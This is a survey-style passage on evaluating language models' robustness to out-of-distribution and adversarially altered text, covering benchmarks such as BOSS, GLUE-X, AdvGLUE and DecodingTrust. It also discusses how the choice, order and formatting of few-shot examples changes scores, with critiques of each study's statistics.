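If a higher ID score reliably brought a higher OOD score, developers could improve robustness just by improving on ordinary tests. Yuan and colleagues looked for such a relation by producing many versions of their models. They varied the size, the number of training steps and examples, and the number of weights they trained, then plotted each version's ID score against its OOD score. They describe three patterns:

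- *Linear.* OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy. This holds for named entities, for sentiment, and for the shifts from Civil Comments to Implicit Hate and ToxiGen.
- *Piecewise linear.* OOD performance rises slowly up to a turning point and then quickly. All three question-answering shifts have this shape, and the bend is sharpest from SQuAD to SearchQA.
- *V-shaped.* OOD accuracy first falls as ID accuracy rises, then recovers. This happens in all three inference shifts, from MNLI to ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI.

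They explain the V by suggesting that models of middling ability learn a distracting task, such as checking whether two sentences share words, and that better models learn to ignore it. They explain the bend similarly, suggesting that models pick up shortcuts before they learn the task properly. They didn't test either explanation directly. The categories are also approximate, since Yuan and colleagues count the sentiment plots as linear even though these contain two lines with different slopes, and they removed outlying points by hand before fitting.

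Research on images had found a much more regular pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that OOD accuracy closely followed a straight line once they rescaled both axes:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}) + b$$

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and a and b are the line's slope and intercept. Across 1,060 models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.5% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set built in the same way. For satellite photos from later years, it explained 98.4%.

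The rescaling matters for comparing the two studies because a straight line on these axes can be curved on ordinary axes. With a = 1 and b = −1, raising ID accuracy from 50% to 70% raises OOD accuracy from 16% to 32%, while raising ID accuracy from 90% to 99% raises OOD accuracy from 61% to 91%. This slow rise followed by a fast one resembles the piecewise pattern in BOSS, which could therefore be partly due to the choice of axes. The choice of axes can't explain the V-shaped pattern, because rescaling never changes which of two scores is higher.

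Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) give some support to this reading in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including NewsQA and SearchQA. Using a similar rescaling, they found an approximately linear trend among fully fine-tuned models. However, they averaged performance over the 15 datasets, which could hide bends in individual ones.

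They also use the line to define *effective robustness*, how far a model's OOD score lies above what the line predicts from its ID score. Two training methods designed for robustness, one of them FreeLB, had no noticeable effect on it. The results for five such methods on BOSS were similar. FreeLB was the most useful and helped on more than half of the datasets, but usually only a little. The worst was an ensemble method meant to stop models from relying on known biases in a dataset. It lowered accuracy on every dataset it was tried on except SemEval.

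### When the line breaks

Even for image models, the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue samples ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on samples from a new hospital.

In BOSS, the shift from Civil Comments to AdvCivil reverses the relation, so that models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models came to rely more on shortcuts that the adversarial alterations remove. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show more generally that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated.

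A difference in label balance may explain the AdvCivil results more simply. LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, scored 89.70% on Civil Comments and 20.17% on AdvCivil, while T0-3B, without examples, scored 10.60% and 80.92%. This is what we would expect if about 90% of Civil Comments items are benign, about 80% of AdvCivil items are toxic, and LLaMA-7B nearly always answers "benign" while T0-3B nearly always answers "toxic". With those label proportions, any training that makes a model more likely to answer "benign" will tend to raise its ID score and lower its OOD score, even if the model has become no worse at recognising toxicity.

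A good result on one OOD set may also fail to carry over to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on one inference dataset and tested them on seven others throughout training. Scores on two OOD sets may rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task, so they first removed that effect. For each OOD set d, they fitted a curve f^d that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, and took the remainder at each training checkpoint t:

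$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{ID})$$

They then correlated the remainders for each pair of OOD sets. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and neither larger models nor a different training set produced a consistent pattern. The accuracies also varied widely. OPT-30B, fine-tuned on image captions from the SNLI dataset, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where chance is 50%. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words. These results support using several OOD sets per task, as BOSS does. The experiments covered only inference and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

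### Fine-tuning against in-context learning

Yuan and colleagues also compared their small fine-tuned models with larger models that learned the task from examples in the prompt. The table lists scores for the fine-tuned models and for one of the larger models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022. The OOD columns show averages over each task's three test sets.

| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | text-davinci-003, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | text-davinci-003, OOD |
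|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models won every ID comparison but lost on four of the five OOD averages. Yuan and colleagues conclude that in-context learning should have priority on OOD data. The results on individual datasets support this less strongly, since the prompted text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned models on only nine of the 15 OOD sets, and gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, beat them on seven.

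The examples in these prompts came from the ID dataset, so a prompt might contain labelled Amazon reviews followed by a tweet to classify. In a second setting, the examples came from the OOD dataset's training data. This made little difference outside question answering. On DynaSent, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.46% with no examples, 77.18% with Amazon reviews and 79.10% with DynaSent sentences. On SemEval, text-davinci-003 did better with Amazon reviews (68.88%) than with tweets (65.14%). If labelling conventions were the main obstacle, examples from the OOD dataset should have helped more, although a handful may be too few to convey its conventions. A later section covers how much scores depend on the choice of examples.

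The comparison is biased against the fine-tuned models because Yuan and colleagues chose the OOD sets partly because they were hard for a fine-tuned T5. Models of that kind were bound to score low, just as BERT was bound to do badly on items chosen because they fooled other copies of BERT. GLUE-X did not select its datasets this way and got the opposite result. With one example per label in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 66.9 on the OOD sets, against 74.6 for the fine-tuned ELECTRA-large, and scored higher only on sentiment. Yang and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison, since the two models learned the tasks in different ways.

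Size is another confounder. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that most earlier studies compared huge prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones. They tested both methods on the same OPT models, with 16 examples each. The OOD test was HANS, an inference dataset designed so that models relying on shared words do badly. After training on the inference task RTE, the fine-tuned models scored 12 points higher than the prompted ones at 6.7 billion parameters, 11 points higher at 13 billion, and 2 points lower at 30 billion. But many of the prompted models were close to chance, so most of these sizes may be too small for in-context learning to work well.

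Awadalla and colleagues' results help reconcile these findings. Prompted models had higher effective robustness, meaning they did better on OOD data than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But the best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than ten points on SQuAD, and the two had similar OOD scores. Fine-tuning led to a larger drop from a higher starting point. For someone choosing a model, the OOD score matters more than the size of the drop.

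The question remains open, and *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) describes the evidence on fine-tuning and in-context learning as mixed. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses artificial languages defined by exact rules, again finds fine-tuning better on in-distribution data.

### How a benchmark weighs its own items

An average score depends on the mix of items within a dataset as well as on its source. Counting every item equally makes sense if the items are a random sample of the uses that matter. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested this assumption on four benchmarks, including ANLI. They recorded whether each answer was right or wrong (or its score, for a summarising task) in a table with a row for each item and a column for each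 model. They then shuffled each column, which leaves every model's average unchanged but breaks any link between items. The real rows resembled each other more than the shuffled ones, so models tend to succeed and fail on the same groups of items.

A benchmark with many items of one kind favours models that are good at that kind. When Ailem and colleagues grouped similar items and reweighted them, some models moved as many as five places in the ranking. On ANLI, the items in a group seemed to have a common reason for failure, such as arithmetic, more than a common topic.

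They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. Scores on three of the benchmarks changed by up to 10%, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the weightings. This is weaker evidence of links between items, because random weighting changes scores even when items are unrelated. With roughly 1,200 unrelated items and a model that gets about half of them right, the highest and lowest of 100,000 randomly weighted scores would be about 12 points apart. The swaps mainly show that the top two models were too close to separate with a test of that size.

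### OOD tests in 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (November 2026), a paper on a different family of models, still names BOSS and GLUE-X as the benchmarks that advanced OOD testing for language. It also separates two kinds of shift that both benchmarks mix. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, which is mostly the case for the tweets in BOSS. In a correlation shift, a shortcut that worked in training stops working or reverses, as happens with HANS in GLUE-X.

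Recent studies apply the same design to narrower tasks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that flag malicious prompts. It reports AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on new items from sources it had trained on, and 0.912 on items from a source left out of training. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trains detectors of machine-written text on one benchmark and tests them on others. Performance fell, and training on several benchmarks together did not fully solve the problem. The detectors' confidence scores were also of little use for identifying unfamiliar material. Across ten topics left out of training, one detector put 99.4% of its predictions in the most confident range.

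*The Generalization Spectrum* argues against dividing test data into two groups, ID and OOD, because this hides how performance declines with distance from the training data. It instead takes individual training problems and builds variants at three distances: the same problem in another language, the same problem with a new story around it, and a different problem in the same category.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem of unknown training data by using a small model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories. These stories should contain practically no typos, so a misspelled word is almost certainly new to the model. The method can't be applied to a chatbot that has already learned from much of the internet.

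## ChatGPT in 2023: testing a model whose training data are unknown

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, by Wang and colleagues, appeared in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released the chatbot. It compares ChatGPT with nine other language models on adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Every test was zero-shot, and each prompt gave a short instruction, such as to answer "positive" or "negative". The tests were small because OpenAI did not yet let outside programs query ChatGPT.

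The data came from four sources:

- *AdvGLUE.* Wang and colleagues used 576 of the 738 items in the public development set.
- *ANLI.* They used the 1,200 test items of the third round.
- *Flipkart.* They took 331 product reviews, each 150 to 160 characters long, from a 2022 collection from an Indian shopping site.
- *DDXPlus.* They sampled 100 artificial patients from a 2022 medical dataset. The model received a patient's age, sex, first symptom and answers to a doctor's questions, and had to pick the disease from a list of about 50.

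ChatGPT also translated 30 AdvGLUE sentences into Chinese and scored below OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. The paper gives the total as 2,089 examples, but the sample sizes it lists add up to 2,237. The SST-2 and QNLI sets each have 148 examples, which is exactly the difference, so the paper's total probably omits one of them.

The first six rows below show what Wang and colleagues call the attack success rate (ASR), where lower is better. The last two show F1 scores, where higher is better.

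| Test | Random guessing | DeBERTa-L | Flan-T5-L | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 66.9 | 40.5 | 44.6 | 39.9 |
| QQP | 50.0 | 39.7 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 18.0 |
| MNLI | 66.7 | 64.5 | 48.8 | 44.6 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 60.5 | 56.8 | 34.6 | 24.7 |
| ANLI | 66.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 62.9 | 55.3 |
| Flipkart | 20.0 | 60.6 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
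| DDXPlus | 4.0 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 19.6 | 20.2 |

ChatGPT had the best score on every test, though it tied with DeBERTa, a far smaller model, on Flipkart. It still made many mistakes. For example, it judged that "What are the best things in Hog Kong?" was not equivalent to the same question about "the best thing in Hong Kong".

### Error rates and sampling error

The figures in the first six rows are plain error rates. A true attack success rate (ASR) divides by the number of items that the model answered correctly in their unaltered form, and ANLI's items have no unaltered form. For AdvGLUE, the best evidence comes from the RTE task, where all ten models' scores correspond to a whole number of errors out of all 81 items. ChatGPT made 20 errors and text-davinci-003 made 28. The entries for random guessing, 50.0 with two labels and 66.7 with three, would be the same under either measure.

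The study therefore doesn't show how much the alterations hurt ChatGPT, which may have mislabelled some of the original sentences too. On ANLI, ChatGPT's error rate of 55.3% means an accuracy of 44.7%, close to the 44.4% that RoBERTa, a 2019 model, had reached on the same round after training on ANLI.

Small samples make some of the comparisons meaningless. The standard error of ChatGPT's score on the 148 SST-2 items is

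$$\sqrt{\frac{0.399 \times 0.601}{148}} \approx 0.040$$

Two standard errors are about 8 points, so the true error rate could plausibly be between 32% and 48%. ChatGPT made 59 errors on this task and Flan-T5 made 60, a difference of one sentence. The combined AdvGLUE results are more informative. ChatGPT made 183 errors on the 576 items (32%) and text-davinci-003 made 248 (43%), and sampling error could explain only about 6 points of that gap.

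Some of the other models were hardly doing the tasks. GPT-J and BLOOM, two open models of very different sizes, had identical scores on all six adversarial tests and on Flipkart, most likely because each gave the same label to nearly every item in a test. Flan-T5 matched their scores on QQP, QNLI and RTE. ChatGPT's lead over such models may reflect its ability to follow a short instruction more than its resistance to altered text.

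### What counts as OOD for a model trained on the web

Because OpenAI kept ChatGPT's training data secret, Wang and colleagues ruled out GLUE-X, in case those data included all of GLUE. They chose Flipkart and DDXPlus because both datasets came out in 2022, and ChatGPT was reportedly trained on text up to 2021.

A late release date reduces the risk of contamination, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is new. Shoppers may have posted the Flipkart reviews years before anyone collected them. Even newly written reviews can closely resemble old ones. If a model was trained on millions of reviews of kettles and phones, another kettle review will differ little from its training data. Wang and colleagues call their datasets "out-of-example", meaning that the items themselves were absent from training, and concede that product reviews and medical diagnosis are so common online that the data may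 not be OOD. They suggest testing on rarer subjects.

A drop in score is hard to interpret when the training data are unknown. Yu and colleagues point out that a pretrained model's drop on new data may reflect how far those data are from everything the model has learned from, including its pretraining text. A small drop is just as ambiguous. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when its goal or its way of interacting with users changes.

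*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a definition that treats each stage of training separately. These stages usually include pretraining on raw text, training on instructions paired with good responses, and training on people's preferences between responses. An input x is OOD for stage k if it is sufficiently unlikely under that stage's data distribution D^(k), for example if

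$$p_{D^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

where τ_k is a threshold set for that stage. The input is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for any stage that matters to the task. A film review in biblical English, for instance, might be fairly ordinary by the standards of pretraining but very unusual among instructions. This definition is clearer than a single division into ID and OOD, but a tester cannot apply it to ChatGPT without knowing what data each stage used.

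Data released after a model's training cut-off also become less useful for testing over time. In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) argue that contamination is hard to rule out for a closed model that its developer keeps updating. Test items sent to a chatbot may end up in the training data of its next version, because companies have an incentive to collect what users type and retrain on tasks where the model did badly (*NLP Evaluation in trouble*, 2023). Benchmark makers can add a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers filter out the files, but it doesn't help them filter out similar text from other sources.

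*LUNA* (2023) warns that benchmarks based on a cut-off date may soon become outdated because the models keep changing. Flipkart and DDXPlus quickly became outdated in this way. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) used both as OOD tests for Mixtral, which came out in late 2023, after both datasets. Based on Mixtral's results, they suspected that it was more familiar with the Flipkart reviews than the older Llama 2 was.

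### DecodingTrust: newer attacks and unusual styles

*DecodingTrust* (2023) is a broader assessment of GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, and its successor GPT-4. It includes AdvGLUE++, a set of sentences altered to mislead three open chatbots rather than the BERT and RoBERTa models used for AdvGLUE. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78.2% on AdvGLUE to 55.6% on sentences altered to mislead one of these chatbots, Alpaca, and GPT-3.5's fell from 67.4% to 49.2%. A model that scored well on the 2021 test could still be misled by newer attacks, even ones designed for a different model.

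To test OOD robustness, *DecodingTrust* creates unusual data by rewriting the 872 sentences of the SST-2 development set. Some versions change only words, by adding typos and spaces or replacing "do" with "doth". In others, a paraphrasing model rewrites the whole sentence in the style of a tweet, Shakespeare, the Bible or romantic poetry. Tweets are the familiar comparison because they are common online. In the strict setting, the paraphrasing model always picks the most probable word and stays closer to the original meaning. The looser setting produces a stronger style and is the one used for the whole-sentence results below.

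| Version of SST-2 | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| Typos and extra spaces | 87.4% | 93.8% |
| Shakespearean words | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Tweet | 81.0% | 90.6% |
| Romantic poetry | 69.3% | 85.8% |
| Shakespeare | 64.6% | 83.1% |
| Bible | 63.1% | 83.1% |

Both models did worse on the old-fashioned styles than on tweets, though GPT-4 did much better on them than GPT-3.5. But some of the drop may come from the rewriting. With the strict setting, GPT-3.5 scored 80.1% on the Shakespearean versions, over 15 points higher than in the table. The looser setting may have made the style harder to understand or lost the sentiment of some sentences, leaving them with the wrong label.

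Another experiment suggests that unfamiliar style accounts for at least some of the errors. GPT-3.5 scored 67.7% on the looser Shakespearean versions when the prompt included eight solved examples in ordinary English, and 74.2% when the eight examples were in Shakespearean style. The test sentences were the same both times, so the extra correct answers must have been on sentences whose labels still made sense.

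These styles are less clearly OOD. Shakespeare and the Bible make up a small share of the web, but training data that cover most of it almost certainly include both. The original sentences may also have been in the training data. If so, the models may have partly memorised them, and rewriting them would remove that advantage as well as change the style.

### Questions about events after the cut-off

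*DecodingTrust* also divides data by date, using multiple-choice questions about the news from a collection called RealtimeQA. It counts 855 questions from 2020 as in-distribution and 263 from January to March 2023 as OOD. A model should answer the first set, and refuse questions in the second that it has no way of knowing. The test therefore reports the refusal rate and the accuracy on the questions that a model does answer, as well as overall accuracy. The three are related by

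$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{accuracy when answering}$$

| Model and year of questions | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2020 | 73.5% | 15.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4, 2020 | 77.4% | 14.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 44.5% | 35.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 20.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |

GPT-4 had much lower overall accuracy than GPT-3.5 on the 2023 questions because it answered far fewer of them. It answered 72 of the 263 and got 53 right (74%), while GPT-3.5 answered 169 and got 117 right (69%). When *DecodingTrust* added "I don't know" to the answer options, GPT-4 refused 89% of the 2023 questions, but it also became more cautious on the 2020 questions, where its accuracy fell from 77% to 61%.

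Both models were right about 70% of the time when they answered questions about events after their training. *DecodingTrust* attributes this to questions whose answers a model can infer. A question's date alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model should refuse it.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design in June 2026 with questions from 2023 and from August to December 2025. It tested open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and required an exact answer instead of a choice from a list. One question, dated 20 November 2025, asked which illness could be more severe in the US that year because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates. A model could reasonably guess flu without any news from that period in its training data.

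Kini and colleagues studied whether training a model to reason step by step damages other behaviour. Before this training, the models answered 6.31% of the 2023 questions correctly and 5.22% of the 2025 ones. Accuracy was so low, even on events within their training period, that the gap of about one percentage point is very weak evidence about generalisation. The strict marking may have lowered the scores by rejecting correct answers that were worded differently.

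Refusal rates varied much more. The ordinary models refused 25% of the 2025 questions. Models trained to imitate written reasoning refused 77% of them, but they also refused 74% of the 2023 questions, so they were not distinguishing events they could know about from events they could not. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, refused 17% of the 2025 questions.

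These tests mainly measure knowledge of events and the tendency to admit ignorance. When a model trained on film reviews labels a kettle review, the review contains everything it needs. A question about last week's news usually does not contain the information needed to answer it, and a model that has never received that information cannot get it by generalising. Recognising that the information is missing is useful, but it is a separate ability from generalisation. A test of generalisation over time needs new items that contain all the necessary information, such as a recent article followed by questions about its contents.

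### Whether adversarial and OOD robustness go together

Adversarial and OOD failures may both come from a model's reliance on shortcuts, which can fail when an attacker disrupts them or when the text comes from a new source. Reducing this reliance should then help with both.

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared ways of changing a model's training data. Adding data, whether taken from other datasets or made by altering existing examples, improved both OOD accuracy and adversarial robustness. Earlier work had found that filtering the training data improved OOD accuracy on natural language inference, but Gokhale and colleagues found that it reduced OOD accuracy on question answering.

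Yang and colleagues tested whether a remedy for one kind of failure also works for the other. Their study covers Llama 2 in two sizes and Mixtral. In one remedy, designed for adversarial text, the model looks for suspicious words, rewrites the input, answers and then checks its answer. In the other, designed for OOD text, it rewrites the input to resemble familiar examples. The adversarial remedy had mixed effects:

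| Model | Altered prompts, before and after | Flipkart reviews, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 77.4% → 58.3% | 75.7% → 80.5% |
| Mixtral | 80.2% → 85.5% | 80.7% → 84.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that remedies transfer only to a limited extent. They report that the relation between the two kinds of robustness was neutral for the smaller Llama 2 model, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral.

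The claim about limited transfer is reasonable, but the evidence for the three different relations is weak. Each line was fitted to scores from only three or four versions of the method per benchmark, after rescaling so that the lowest score became 0 and the highest became 1. Mixtral's accuracy on 300 Flipkart reviews ranged only from 80.7% to 85.0%, a difference that could be mostly chance, but the rescaling stretched it to fill the whole scale. The smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy of 60.0% on DDXPlus also looks like a misprint, because the recall beside it is 16.0% and accuracy equals recall everywhere else in that table. Yang and colleagues caution that poor results on a single benchmark strongly influenced the negative relation.

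A much larger comparison suggests that adversarial and OOD robustness are positively linked. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models for adversarial robustness on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and for OOD robustness on the restyled sentences from *DecodingTrust*. The two scores had a correlation of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83).

| Model | Adversarial score | OOD score |
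|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 77.2 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.6 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 61.6 | 88.1 |

The adversarial score is the unweighted average of the AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ scores. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), describing an earlier version of the platform, list 576 items for AdvGLUE and 38,054 for AdvGLUE++. Each AdvGLUE item therefore counts about 66 times as much as an AdvGLUE++ item.

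General ability probably explains much of the correlation. The models range from 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of early 2026, and a weak model will do badly on both tests even if it has no special weakness to altered text. The two tests also overlap, since both include classifying the sentiment of SST-2 sentences. In the same study, scores for avoiding factual errors and for writing secure code correlated at 0.73, although these tasks have much less in common. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, the correlation between adversarial and OOD scores is only about 0.5, although some decline is normal when the models are more alike.

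Failures to follow the answer format could also strengthen the link. One small open model in the study had an adversarial score of 56.9, but a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 2.6. Deniz and colleagues attribute the drop to a training method that made the model brittle. But random guessing would score between 33 and 50 on these tasks, so the model may often have failed to give a usable label. Such a model would do badly on any classification test, even on unaltered text. A better comparison would first remove the effect of each model's accuracy on unaltered sentences, as Boglioni and colleagues did with in-distribution scores when they compared OOD sets.

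## Few-shot evaluation: how the examples in a prompt change the score

A few-shot score depends on the prompt as well as on the model. The tester chooses the solved examples, their order and their layout, and any of these choices can change the score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### A three-example prompt and its score

This prompt contains three solved examples and one test item:

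> Review: The plot is thin, but I loved every minute. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: Most of the jokes fall flat. Sentiment:

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the tester can compare the probabilities of the permitted labels. If "Negative" has a probability of 0.3 and "Positive" has 0.2, the answer counts as negative, even though half of the probability went to words that aren't labels. The tester can also let the model write and then look for an answer in its text. With this method, a reply of "Mixed" counts as wrong, as does any reply that the marking program can't read.

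Comparing probabilities is harder when the options are whole phrases. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so long options tend to lose. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, usually corrected for this by comparing the likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word). On three datasets they instead divided by the probability that the model gives the same answer without seeing the question:

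$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{examples and question})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

This keeps a phrase from scoring highest just because it is common. Brown and colleagues used it on those three datasets because it raised scores on development data, labelled items set aside for such decisions.

### Why GPT-3 made few-shot scores standard

In 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of labelled examples of a task before testing it. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on more than two dozen datasets without changing its weights. In the few-shot setting they gave it as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

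| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story or set of instructions) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters (50.1%) and a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents (68.0%). These results made few-shot testing attractive, because a developer could run one model on dozens of tasks with no further training and often get close to the fine-tuned scores. Few-shot scores also rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores, so large models gained the most from the examples.

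The LAMBADA result suggests one way examples help. Without examples, the prompt doesn't show that the passage must end after exactly one more word, so a model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as filling in a blank, and several examples in this format made the requirement clear. One example was not enough, and gave a lower score than none. On some other tasks, examples hardly helped. Even with them, GPT-3 did little better than chance on ANLI, the inference test that people wrote to fool models.

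### Transfer to unseen tasks

Few-shot prompting relies on what a model learned in pretraining. In *CrossFit*, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) studied whether training on some tasks makes it easier to learn others from a few examples, though they used the examples for fine-tuning rather than putting them in a prompt. They collected 160 language tasks and split them into seen and unseen tasks in eight different ways. They trained a 139-million-parameter model on the seen tasks, then fine-tuned it separately on each unseen task, with 16 examples per label for classification and 32 examples for most other tasks.

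The score is the *average relative gain* (ARG) over fine-tuning the same model without the first stage:

$$ARG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i^{\text{with}} - s_i^{\text{without}}}{s_i^{\text{without}}}$$

Here n is the number of unseen tasks and s_i is the score on task i. If the score on one task rises from 50% to 70% (a gain of 40%) and the score on another falls from 40% to 30% (a loss of 25%), the ARG is 7.5%. The measure heavily weights tasks with low starting scores, since a rise from 5% to 10% counts as a gain of 100%.

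With a random split of the tasks, training on all the seen tasks gave an average relative gain (ARG) of 35%. Across all splits and training methods, about half of the unseen tasks improved by more than 5%, and 13% got worse by more than 5%. For ten unseen classification tasks, training on 45 other classification tasks gave about the same ARG (11.7%) as training on 45 non-classification tasks (11.9%). Ye and colleagues conclude that their task categories may not match how models transfer skills.

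### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 possible orders of four labelled film-review sentences on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, and others about 50%, which is chance. No order was good for every model. One that scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model scored 51.6% with the next largest. The rank correlation of the 24 scores between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was only 0.05.

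Larger models were more stable on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 93.9% on the film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but it averaged 71.2% on distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3. Testing this model was expensive, so these figures come from only two sets of examples, each tested in 12 orders.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found the same instability and traced it to three biases. In one case they reversed a prompt's two examples, and the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters fell from 88.5% to 51.3%. The biases are:

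- *Majority-label bias.* The model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt. This helps explain why a single example can hurt. On a topic-classification test, the same model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that example's label.
- *Recency bias.* The model favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative.
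- *Common-token bias.* The model favours words that were common in its training data. On the topic test it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two were equally frequent among the correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for these biases by replacing the test item with text that has no content, such as "N/A". With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. The correction divides the probability of each label by its probability for "N/A":

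$$q_y \propto \frac{p_y}{p_y^{\text{N/A}}}$$

Suppose the model gives a review a 58% probability of being positive. The corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the label changes to negative.

With four examples in the prompt, calibrating the model's output probabilities raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on a news-topic test from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9%, but the largest model's only from 93.6% to 94.3%. A model can therefore separate the classes well and still get a low few-shot score because its decision threshold is in the wrong place. For one film-review prompt, moving the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

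The correction doesn't remove the effect of order. When Lu and colleagues applied it to their own prompts, accuracy was much higher but the variance was still large. The correction can also estimate the bias wrongly. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later methods that replace "N/A" with random words from the task's texts or estimate the bias from a batch of inputs. *Order Matters* (2025), which separates the effect of example choice from that of order, also finds that order is important and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

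### Formatting

Even with the same examples in the same order, a prompt's layout can change the score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as capital letters, spacing, the separator between "Passage" and its text, and whether answer options were labelled with letters or Roman numerals. They tested 53 tasks with ten random formats each and reported the *spread*, the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

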